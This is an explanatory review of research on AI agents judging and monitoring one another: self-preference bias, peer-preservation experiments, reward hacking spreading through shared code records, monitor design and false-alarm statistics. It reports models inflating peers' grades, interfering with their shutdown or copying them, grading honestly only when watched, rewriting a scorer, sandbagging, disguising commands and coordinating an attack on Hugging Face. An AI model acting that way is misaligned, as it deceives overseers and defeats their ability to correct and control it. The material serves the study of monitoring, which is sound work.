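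Newer models differ in whether they favor their own answers or those of other models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions and used two other models to score the answers. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with other models' answers that had nearly the same score, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a judge picked its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it picked the other model's answer both times.

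Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. But a judge whose rate is close to its baseline isn't necessarily fair. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of comparisons, and its baseline was also 0.7%, because its choices depended almost entirely on which answer came first.

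This method can't fully separate a judge's preference for its own work from a preference for a certain style. A judge that likes short bulleted answers, and also writes them, will favour its own answers even if it can't identify who wrote them. Yang, Hu and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the most affected models by having them compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won a majority of the five comparisons won overall, so a single attractive feature had less influence.

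### Inflating a peer's score

Self-preference and self-attribution bias are biases in how a model judges its own work. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model will grade another agent honestly when a low grade would get that agent shut down.

In one scenario, the assessor summarises another agent's financial results for a year and grades them from A to C under the company's guidelines. The results show steady losses, so the correct grade is C, which triggers the agent's shutdown. In another scenario, the assessor marks 20 of the agent's answers against a benchmark, and an honest total falls below the shutdown threshold. The assessor has no instructions to protect the agent in either scenario.

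The assessor also learns how its past work with the agent went, from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. A good peer had been cooperative and had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral peer had a mixed record and a score of 5.2, and a bad peer had been uncooperative and had a score of 2.1. The work is the same for all three, so the grades would be the same too if past cooperation had no influence.

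All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested showed some form of peer-preservation. It was stronger towards cooperative peers, but models protected uncooperative ones too. Besides inflating a peer's scores, some models interfered with its shutdown or tried to save a copy of it. Because these behaviours differ, the rates of up to 99% that drew most attention need careful reading. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, but this is the rate of interfering with a shutdown, not of inflating a grade.

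The models also responded differently to the grading task. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, and reasoned that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Dietrich (2026) reports in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* that GPT 5.2 misreported results at a moderate rate regardless of the peer's history. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

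Dietrich argues that an open refusal is safer than an inflated score, because the operator knows something is wrong and can reconsider the instruction, whereas an inflated score looks like any other result. An assessor that won't do its job whenever it disagrees with the consequences is still a problem.

Some models graded accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and inflated scores when they didn't. If an assessor can tell when a spot check is happening, the check will make it look more honest than it is. Dietrich suggests giving the assessor identical work with and without signs of monitoring, and treating any consistent difference in scores as a failure.

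### Objections and a replication

These scenarios are artificial, and the models may have recognised them as tests. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* notes that some critics think the results reflect the design of the experiment more than any cooperation between AIs. Google DeepMind found that models' earlier attempts to prevent their own shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. But Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

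"We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation," Potter wrote on X, in a post that the same article quotes. The term "peer-preservation" describes only what the models did. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitating patterns in the training data, and applying safety training about avoiding harm too broadly.

Other researchers have since repeated the experiments on five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again protected their peers, and protected good peers more than bad ones. The size of the effect was less consistent. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points off. The original team then re-ran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up as before and also got different results, so the model behind Google's interface may have changed. A rate measured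 one month may therefore not predict how the same product behaves the next.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. This is evidence against the original team's suggestion of "something resembling AI solidarity", quoted in Rogelberg (2026), *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*. It fits better with the team's other suggestion, a general aversion to harming others. An AI system that grades people's work could therefore have the same bias.

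Neither greater capability nor more reasoning reliably reduces peer-preservation. Allowing more reasoning raised the rate in Gemini 3 Flash, lowered it in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in Kimi K3. This comparison used a task other than grading. Within one model family, larger models generally protected their peers less, but the rate didn't fall steadily with size.

Training can also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it much. In one small model, the combined rate of protective behaviours was 16.3% after the first stage of training, 17.5% after the second and 15.1% after the third. Over the same period, the rate of grading honestly only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Another behaviour became rarer, so a developer who tracked only that one would have thought the training was working.

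### Leniency from knowing the consequences

An assessor may become more lenient just from learning the consequences of its verdict, even if it has no history with the agent. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether each of the same 1,520 answers was safe. They changed only one sentence in the instructions, which told the judge what would happen to the model that wrote the answers. The table shows the percentage of subtly harmful answers that each judge flagged as unsafe in one of the three sets of questions.

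| Judge | No consequences given | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to shutdown | High scores lead to release to millions of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39 | 33 | 33 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33 | 26 | 31 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 33 | 33 | 31 |

Gupta and colleagues predicted that the threat of shutdown would have the largest effect, which would have fit with judges trying to protect the other model. They also expected judges concerned about the public to be stricter when the model might be released to millions of users. Neither prediction held, and the researchers suggest that the models have learned a general habit of avoiding conflict. The judges also flagged fewer harmless answers in most cases, so part of the change was probably a reluctance to flag anything.

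DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, but a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgements found no mention of the consequences. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, by contrast, Kimi K2.5's reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification in 99% of the runs where it protected its peer. The two results come from different models and tasks, and a keyword search can miss mentions that are worded differently. Still, reading an assessor's reasoning may be a good way to catch deliberate protection but often miss ordinary leniency.

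### Choosing an assessor

Giving the assessor a fresh context is the easiest precaution and has the strongest evidence behind it. It directly addresses self-attribution bias, and it can also remove the assessor's record of working with the actor, which made peer-preservation worse. It does little about self-preference, because the model's own style remains in the text.

Using a different model as the assessor deals with both self-attribution bias and self-preference, because the assessor no longer judges its own work. It should preferably come from another developer, since Khullar and colleagues cite research in which models also favoured the output of closely related models. It also has to be good at the task. Most of the apparent self-preference in the earlier studies turned out to be poor judgement on hard questions, and a weaker model could easily make more mistakes than a capable but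 biased one. A different model is also unlikely to stop peer-preservation, because models protected even human employees.

Hiding the author's identity from the judge is easy but probably less effective. Dietrich proposes it for a system in which three agents assess political statements and a supervisor combines their scores. The supervisor would see each agent's role, such as "critical" or "charitable", but not which model filled it. Dietrich hasn't tested this, and labels had little effect in the experiments on code review. A model may also respond to its own style even when it isn't told who wrote the text. Hiding how well the two agents worked together in the past may matter more than hiding their names.

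Peer-preservation is mostly a reason to hide the consequences of an assessment from the model making it. The assessor can report a score and its reasons, while a separate program applies the threshold and decides what happens next. The assessor then can't tell whether a score of 4 will lead to a shutdown, a retry or nothing. Hiding the consequences should also prevent the leniency that Gupta and colleagues found. But their judges still missed most of the subtly harmful answers when the instructions mentioned no consequences, so overall detection and false-alarm rates need separate tests.

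Hiding the consequences from an assessor takes some care. In the peer-preservation experiments, the assessors learned about their peers from documents they came across during the task, so leaving the threshold out of the instructions isn't enough if the assessor can open the file that contains it. Some assessors also need to know what is at stake. One that judges the severity of a bug in a payment system, for example, should know what the bug could do to customers, but it doesn't need to know what a bad review would do to the agent that wrote the code.

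## Responding when a peer finds a fault

An assessment prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The earliest response is to stop an action before it takes effect. Once the work is done, an assessor can reject it, warn other agents, penalise the actor, or report the problem to a person. The later the response, the more time other agents have to copy the faulty behaviour.

### Intervening before an action

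Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, looked for signs that a language-model agent was about to make a mistake. An agent can be "rogue" in their sense without intending harm. Most are confused, and their errors mislead the rest of the team.

The monitor uses the probabilities that the model gives to its possible next words. Suppose an agent has to name a suspect. If it gives one suspect a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, it is fairly sure. If it gives three suspects a third each, it is guessing. Entropy measures the difference:

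entropy = −Σ p × ln p

The sum runs over the options, and p is the probability of each. The entropy is about 0.13 in the first case and 1.10 in the second. The monitor combines entropy with two other statistics about the shape of the probabilities and with the number of turns so far. Barbi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on finished games to predict whether the team would succeed from these numbers. When the predicted chance of success fell below a threshold, the system erased the recent conversation and let the agents try again.

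One of the two test tasks, WhoDunitEnv, is based on the board game Guess Who. In one version, an agent called Accuser has a description of the culprit but can't see the suspects, while another called Intel can see the suspects but doesn't know who is guilty. They exchange questions and answers until Accuser names someone or time runs out. In another version, all the agents can see the suspects, and each knows a few facts about the culprit. Nothing is final until the accusation, so an intervention restarts the whole game.

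In the other task, GovSim, agents fish from a shared stock. The remaining fish double every round, up to the original number, so the group can keep fishing if it limits its catch. A catch can't be undone, so an intervention only makes the agents repeat their latest discussion.

With one reset allowed, the success rate across three models rose by 6.1 to 10.6 percentage points in the Accuser and Intel game and by 4.1 to 7.0 points in the other version. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came with two resets and a longer list of suspects. The GovSim results are less certain. One model kept the fishery going in 55% of games instead of 35%, but that is a difference of only four games out of 20.

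A reset might help regardless of when it happens, so the effect of timing needs a separate test. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the team succeeded in 59.8% of games without resets and 70.1% with the best monitor. With the worst monitor, it succeeded in only 62.0%, although the games were nearly as long. Most of the gain therefore came from the monitor's timing. Resetting only the agent that had set off the alarm didn't help, probably because the misleading messages were still in the conversation.

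### What a needless intervention costs

Barbi and colleagues read 50 of the alarms. In 48%, an agent had shared false information, and in another 28%, an agent was repeating itself, had lost track of its role, or had forgotten something it had been told. They could not identify a problem in the remaining 24%. Games that allowed one reset took 1.4 to 1.6 times as many turns as games that allowed none. The extra turns matter little in a short game, but restarting a coding agent that has worked for hours could waste far more time.

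Ending a run is riskier, because the run might have succeeded if left alone. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to decide when to end one. The monitor uses combinations of simple signs, such as a failed command together with a repeat of an earlier action. Successful runs also contain occasional failed commands, so the monitor accumulates evidence over the run. At each step it multiplies a running score by a number above 1 if the signs are present and below 1 if they aren't, and it stops the agent when the score passes a threshold.

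On a set of real software problems, letting the monitor stop runs saved 34% of the tokens. The share of finished runs with a correct result rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the monitor also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. At these rates, in a batch of 120 runs, the monitor would stop 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded and 29 of the 98 that would have failed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the developer values a lost success against the computation saved.

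An intervention can also be milder than a restart or a stop. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the chance that an agent will break a rule within its next three steps, and intervenes if the chance is too high. In every combination of model and environment tested, at least one intervention reduced violations. A developer would still have to find out which one works for a given agent.

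Vigilance can reduce a team's output even if nobody stops anything. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had teams of four language-model agents make soup in a fast-moving cooking game, sometimes with one agent secretly working against the team. In some runs, they told the loyal agents to identify and confront whoever was causing a problem. This helped in the hardest case, but it reduced the output of teams with no bad member by 37.5%.

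An uncertainty monitor will also miss an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing. A coding agent that has found a way to cheat on a test may be sure of its next step, so someone still has to check the finished work.

### Rejected work can still spread

The usual response to a bad patch is to reject it. But if the patch stays where other agents can read it, they may learn from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. (An agent here is one model session that submits work.)

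Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer.

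In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it labelled the cheats "accepted" and the honest work "rejected".

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1.

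Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", cheated anyway.

The 59 agents, or 34%, are hard to interpret alone because agents sometimes cheated without seeing an example. One sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Agents that had neither the sentence nor any labels provide a clearer comparison. Of those that could see a teammate's cheat, 54 of 84 cheated.

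There are two likely reasons. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they often mentioned it in their reasoning. The cheat also shows them how to pass, since it is the only code in the record that passes every test. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. This is a general problem for peer monitoring, because the shared record that lets agents check one another's work also shows them how to cheat.

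The next table shows how several changes affected GPT-5.6 Luna. The percentages are the share of agents that cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat.

| Change | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author | 96% | 68% |
| Removing the sentence about how acceptance works | 96% | 81% |
| Removing the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
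| A note in the record admitting that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| An honest agent's note in the record explaining why it stopped | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |

### Warning the other agents

The chat warning named the faulty test and repeated the rule. A second warning helped further. In another experiment, where the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

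Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An honest agent therefore needs a chance to warn its peers before the automatic check reports a result.

Vaid also tested warnings in 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, cheating among the rest was 12% at the end. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

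The spread wasn't inevitable, however. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, offer a way to predict when cheating will grow. In their model, each agent reads k pieces of code that passed the tests and then writes its own. When cheats are still rare, their share of the passing code is multiplied at each step by

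growth factor = k × chance of copying a single cheat / chance of passing honestly

Suppose agents read five examples and copy a lone cheat 10% of the time. If they can solve the problem honestly 80% of the time, the factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63, so cheating dies out. If they can solve it only 30% of the time, the factor is 1.67 and cheating spreads. Cheating spreads on hard problems because there are few honest solutions to dilute the cheats. Vaid's faulty tests are an extreme case because no honest solution can pass.

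The content of a warning matters too. In the cooking game of Heo and colleagues, teams named the bad agent in at least 88% of the affected runs, but naming it wasn't enough for them to recover. Recovery depended on a single message that both named the agent and described the problem, such as a pot with too many tomatoes. The bad agent's behaviour couldn't be changed, so the others had to work around it, and for that they needed to know what had gone wrong. These patterns are observational, because Heo and colleagues didn't assign teams to write one kind of message or the other.

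### What to leave in the shared record

An obvious remedy is to delete rejected cheats from the record, but Vaid didn't test it. It would also need a reviewer that can recognise cheating. In these experiments, deleting everything the automatic check rejected would have removed the honest work and kept the cheats.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't tailor their code to. When a reviewer finds a cheat, the system could move the code to an archive that only reviewers and humans can open, and replace it with a short warning that the test is faulty and the rule still applies. Other agents would then learn about the fault without seeing code that exploits it. Reviewers need the archive to recognise repeated tricks and to restore sound work removed by mistake.

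Even an honest record can encourage cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. It would therefore help to say that the test is under investigation, so that failing it doesn't look like a problem with the code.

Starting a new conversation for the next task also seems to help. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

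The reviewer should also be given less information. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more cheats through when told that the code had passed the tests. Even the reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some genuine solutions.

These findings have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Most of the agents, including all those in the networks, used one model, and models can differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer can't assume that one company's models are immune.

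### Learning what the group punishes

The audit line in Vaid's experiment recorded that the cheat's author had been penalised, so the line was also a public sanction. Agents can lose reward through a bad reputation too, as in LR2. In both cases the system's designer decides how a sanction works, but agents can also learn from one another what to punish.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that do this. Any agent can fire a beam that freezes another agent nearby, and a second hit soon afterwards costs the target 10 points. Firing counts as disapproval, and having the chance to fire but not doing so counts as approval. All agents can see every such event, along with what the agent that made the choice was looking at. Each agent uses these events to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would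 punish what it sees. It then receives an extra reward:

- It gains a small amount if it punishes another agent and its classifier predicts that the group would do so.
- It loses a small amount, usually twice as much, if it punishes and the classifier predicts that the group wouldn't.
- It gains and loses nothing if it doesn't punish.

The agents therefore have a reason to punish what others punish, and their ordinary reward gives them a reason to avoid being punished.

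In one test, agents could plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by settling on one. But half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all of them prefer eating to planting. Agents take on the colour they last planted and can turn grey after eating, so free riders are easy to spot. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more total reward even after subtracting losses from punishment. They punished about as often as ordinary learners, so the benefit came from a change in what they punished.

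The method doesn't ensure that the group learns a good rule. The classifier magnifies whatever pattern was in the early, mostly random punishments. Some groups ended up enforcing blue, which none of the agents preferred. AI reviewers that learn their standards from one another's verdicts could settle on a poor standard in the same way.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifiers after an early stage. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that a classifier forgets how to recognize violations once no agent commits any, much like the LIO harvester that stopped distinguishing cleaning from missed attempts. When agents learned only from sanctions they had observed directly, the group still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as with a public record.

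### Practising on pointless rules

Agents may also need practice at enforcement. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that enforcing a pointless rule can provide it (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2022).

Their agents collect berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, other berries are worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it hard to work out which berry was to blame. Agents trained in one of three conditions:

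- With no rules, nobody had a reason to punish anyone.
- With one rule, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others.
- With an extra "silly" rule, eating a particular harmless berry had the same effect.

Punishment took 35 points from the target. The punisher lost 20 points if the target was unmarked but gained 15 if it was marked, so even a justified punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points.

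Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with either set of rules did, because punishment came soon after the mistake. Their groups also earned more, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishing. For a period in the middle of training, groups with the silly rule earned the most.

Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing rules and obeying them. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever rule it broke, so punishing violations of the silly rule is practice for enforcing the important one. Obeying is specific to each rule, because an agent has to learn which berry to avoid, but better enforcement helps agents learn this faster. The researchers tested this explanation by placing each agent alone in a room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant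 to eat the poisonous berry.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) showed in a formal model that groups do better with more silly rules if the rules impose no burden. Silly rules helped by giving agents more chances to see whether their group enforced rules.

The berry game is weak evidence that AI code reviewers should enforce pointless rules. In the game, the environment marked violators automatically and the researchers supplied the reward for punishing them. For a code reviewer, recognising the violation is usually the hard part, and practice at spotting badly named variables may not help it find security flaws. Planted faults that resemble real ones would probably be better practice.

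### Reporting to a person

Agents sometimes find a problem they cannot fix. In Vaid's experiments, the underlying problem was the faulty test. Rejecting cheats and warning other agents did not fix it, but a person who received one of Claude Opus 5.5's reports could have corrected it for everyone.

A report of a fault has to reach someone who can act on it. The honest agent's explanation in the shared record had almost no effect on its teammates, as the table shows. Vaid also cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop the cheat from spreading.

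*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a system that checks every action before carrying it out and refers two kinds of case to a person. One is an agent's request for an exception to a rule, once the system has refused it. The other is an action that could have serious effects but that the system has no formal way to interpret. The person can authorise a new action or change the rule but can't overrule a failed check, so whatever they approve has to go through the checks again. Repeating the checks is sensible because other agents may have changed the system while the person was deciding.

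People have limited time, so it makes sense to ask them only about actions that are hard to undo. If a monitor is unsure about a conversation between two agents, the system can restart the conversation and lose little. If the monitor is unsure about a change to a live database, the system should hold the change until a person responds, even though the alarm may be false.

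## Testing AI monitors that oversee deployed AI agents

AI companies run many agents on their own systems to write code and do research. As monika_j and Hobbhahn explain in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of these agents, and developers often build the monitors from their own internal models.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of one such system. The first layer is activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. It is followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond at the end. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor reads whole conversations in standard coding deployments, including the chain of thought, and that people see only the conversations that look problematic.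 If the monitor misses a fault, probably nobody will see it. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI can't yet measure with confidence how often the monitor misses faults in real use.

### AI analysts and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had problems that were impossible to solve as required, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

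Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests. The incident is therefore poor evidence about how a live monitor would have performed, but better evidence about using AI to find out afterwards what other AI agents did.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, puts the length of the transcripts at roughly 10,000 novels. The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which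 used roughly $400,000 in credits supplied by OpenAI.

These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took some time to catch errors like these.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another analyst that METR had look at the case suggested that the original account may have been too harsh, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

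METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception either. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so some of the analysts were reviewing copies of themselves. METR didn't notice any lies in the analysts' work but isn't confident it would have noticed them.

METR judged that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but couldn't have covered this much material in the time available. Some findings had firmer support because mistakes in them would be easier to find than mistakes about an agent's motives. For example, METR estimated how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

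The records weren't fully reliable because in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The disguises METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but it might have missed better ones.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyze how concealment affects deterrence. In the standard economic argument, a penalty deters misconduct if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. A developer writes the agent's training objective and can make the penalty very large, so audits can be rare. If cheating gains an agent 1 and the developer audits 1% of runs, any penalty above 100 is enough. But if the agent can erase the evidence, the audit finds nothing and no penalty is large enough. The developer then has to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from cheating, for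 example by giving credit to an agent that stops.

The prospect of an audit can also make misconduct harder to find. The agents in the July incident expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and put much of their effort into defeating it, although OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

### Testing auditors on runs with known faults

METR had no correct answers to check its analysts' reports against, but *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used agents' logs in which human reviewers had already labelled misbehaviour. These logs came from MALT, a collection drawn from METR's benchmarks. METR had tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano as auditors on them in 2025. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with those two models and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second set of logs, which covered risky behaviour by agents working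 for real users.

An auditor can catch more misconduct if it is allowed more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. When the strongest auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the runs without misconduct, they caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately hides what it can do.

Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise. For example, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass, and wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now accept anything. Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was cheating. Auditors missed some subtler cases, and would probably find it harder to catch agents that keep such plans out of their written reasoning.

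The sandbagging figure calls for more caution because most of those runs were artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify those models by questioning them, examining their internal state and training them further, but couldn't do so reliably. The two results are compatible because the second team judged whole models rather than single runs. Still, 80% is unlikely to be a good estimate for a model that hides its abilities without being told to.

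Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so they could compare the results. A deployed system should count a refusal as an unchecked run, because software that treats the absence of an alarm as a pass will approve every run the monitor refuses to assess.

### Why most alarms can be false

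Misconduct is usually rare, so even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, 500 of which involve misconduct. A monitor that catches 95% of those 500 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,500 raises 475 true alarms and 1,990 false ones. Only 19% of its alarms are real, although it classifies 98% of all runs correctly.

At the rates Hall and Thompson found for sandbagging, the same 100,000 runs would produce 400 true alarms and 4,975 false ones. They conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct. If a person spent 20 minutes on each alarm, even the better monitor in the example would create about 820 hours of work.

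A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring a second monitor to agree before alerting anyone. If both monitors have the same error rates and their errors are independent, the second confirms 95% of the 475 true alarms but only 2% of the 1,990 false ones.

| When people receive an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the run | 475 | 1,990 | 19% |
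| Two monitors agree, with independent errors | 451 | 40 | 92% |
| Two monitors agree, and the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 451 | 199 | 69% |

Requiring both monitors to agree also raises the number of bad runs that never reach a person from 25 to 49. The reduction in false alarms depends heavily on the monitors making independent errors. If the second monitor repeats even a tenth of the first one's false alarms, five times as many remain as with independent errors.

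Hall and Thompson think AI auditors are already very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, which doesn't require catching every case. A developer who knows a monitor's error rates can work backwards from the number of alarms:

share of bad runs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the single monitor flags 2.465% of runs, so the estimate is (2.465 − 2)/(95 − 2) = 0.5%, or 500 runs, which is correct. If the false-alarm rate is really 2.2% but the developer still believes it is 2%, the monitor flags 2,664 runs and the formula gives about 714 bad runs instead of the true 500. The method works best for comparing periods or models, if the false-alarm rate stays the same.

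### Why two monitors may make the same mistake

Developers train most language models on much of the same public text, and increasingly on text that other models wrote. Two models can therefore learn the same false belief. If thousands of tutorials teach the same insecure way of handling passwords, both models may approve it. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which shared training data led AI judges to accept statements that other models had made up.

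Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, preferably from a different family, which he describes as unusual in practice. This should help, but monitors can make the same errors even without shared training data, because some runs are hard for any monitor to judge. Suppose 4% of sound runs look suspicious, perhaps because the agent is doing authorised security work. Each monitor flags half of these and no other sound runs, so its false-alarm rate is still 2%. If the monitors decide separately, a quarter of the suspicious-looking runs, or 995, will be flagged by both, which means the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

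A developer can measure how often two monitors raise false alarms on the same runs. The developer collects runs that people have confirmed are sound, finds the ones that the first monitor flags, and calculates what share of these the second monitor also flags. If the monitors' errors are independent and the second monitor has a 2% false-alarm rate, that share should be about 2%.

Overlapping misses matter more when the aim is to catch every bad run, and a developer might therefore alert people whenever either monitor raises an alarm. If the monitors' errors were independent, only about one bad run in the example would escape both, but there would be 3,940 false alarms. If the second monitor instead misses half of the 25 bad runs that the first one misses, about 12 escape, and the developer gets a much smaller benefit from doubling the number of false alarms.

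### Harm that no single run reveals

The tests described so far treat each run as good or bad by itself. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often depends on the group of agents as a whole. A group may lack a safety property that every member has, and may be able to do things that no member can do alone.

Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used Claude to divide the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and had other Claude agents carry them out. Each piece could pass a check that the whole campaign would have failed. Anderson also cites research by Makins and colleagues, in which monitors that read each agent's work separately failed against this kind of attack. He cites a further result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not accept correction even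 if each agent in it does.

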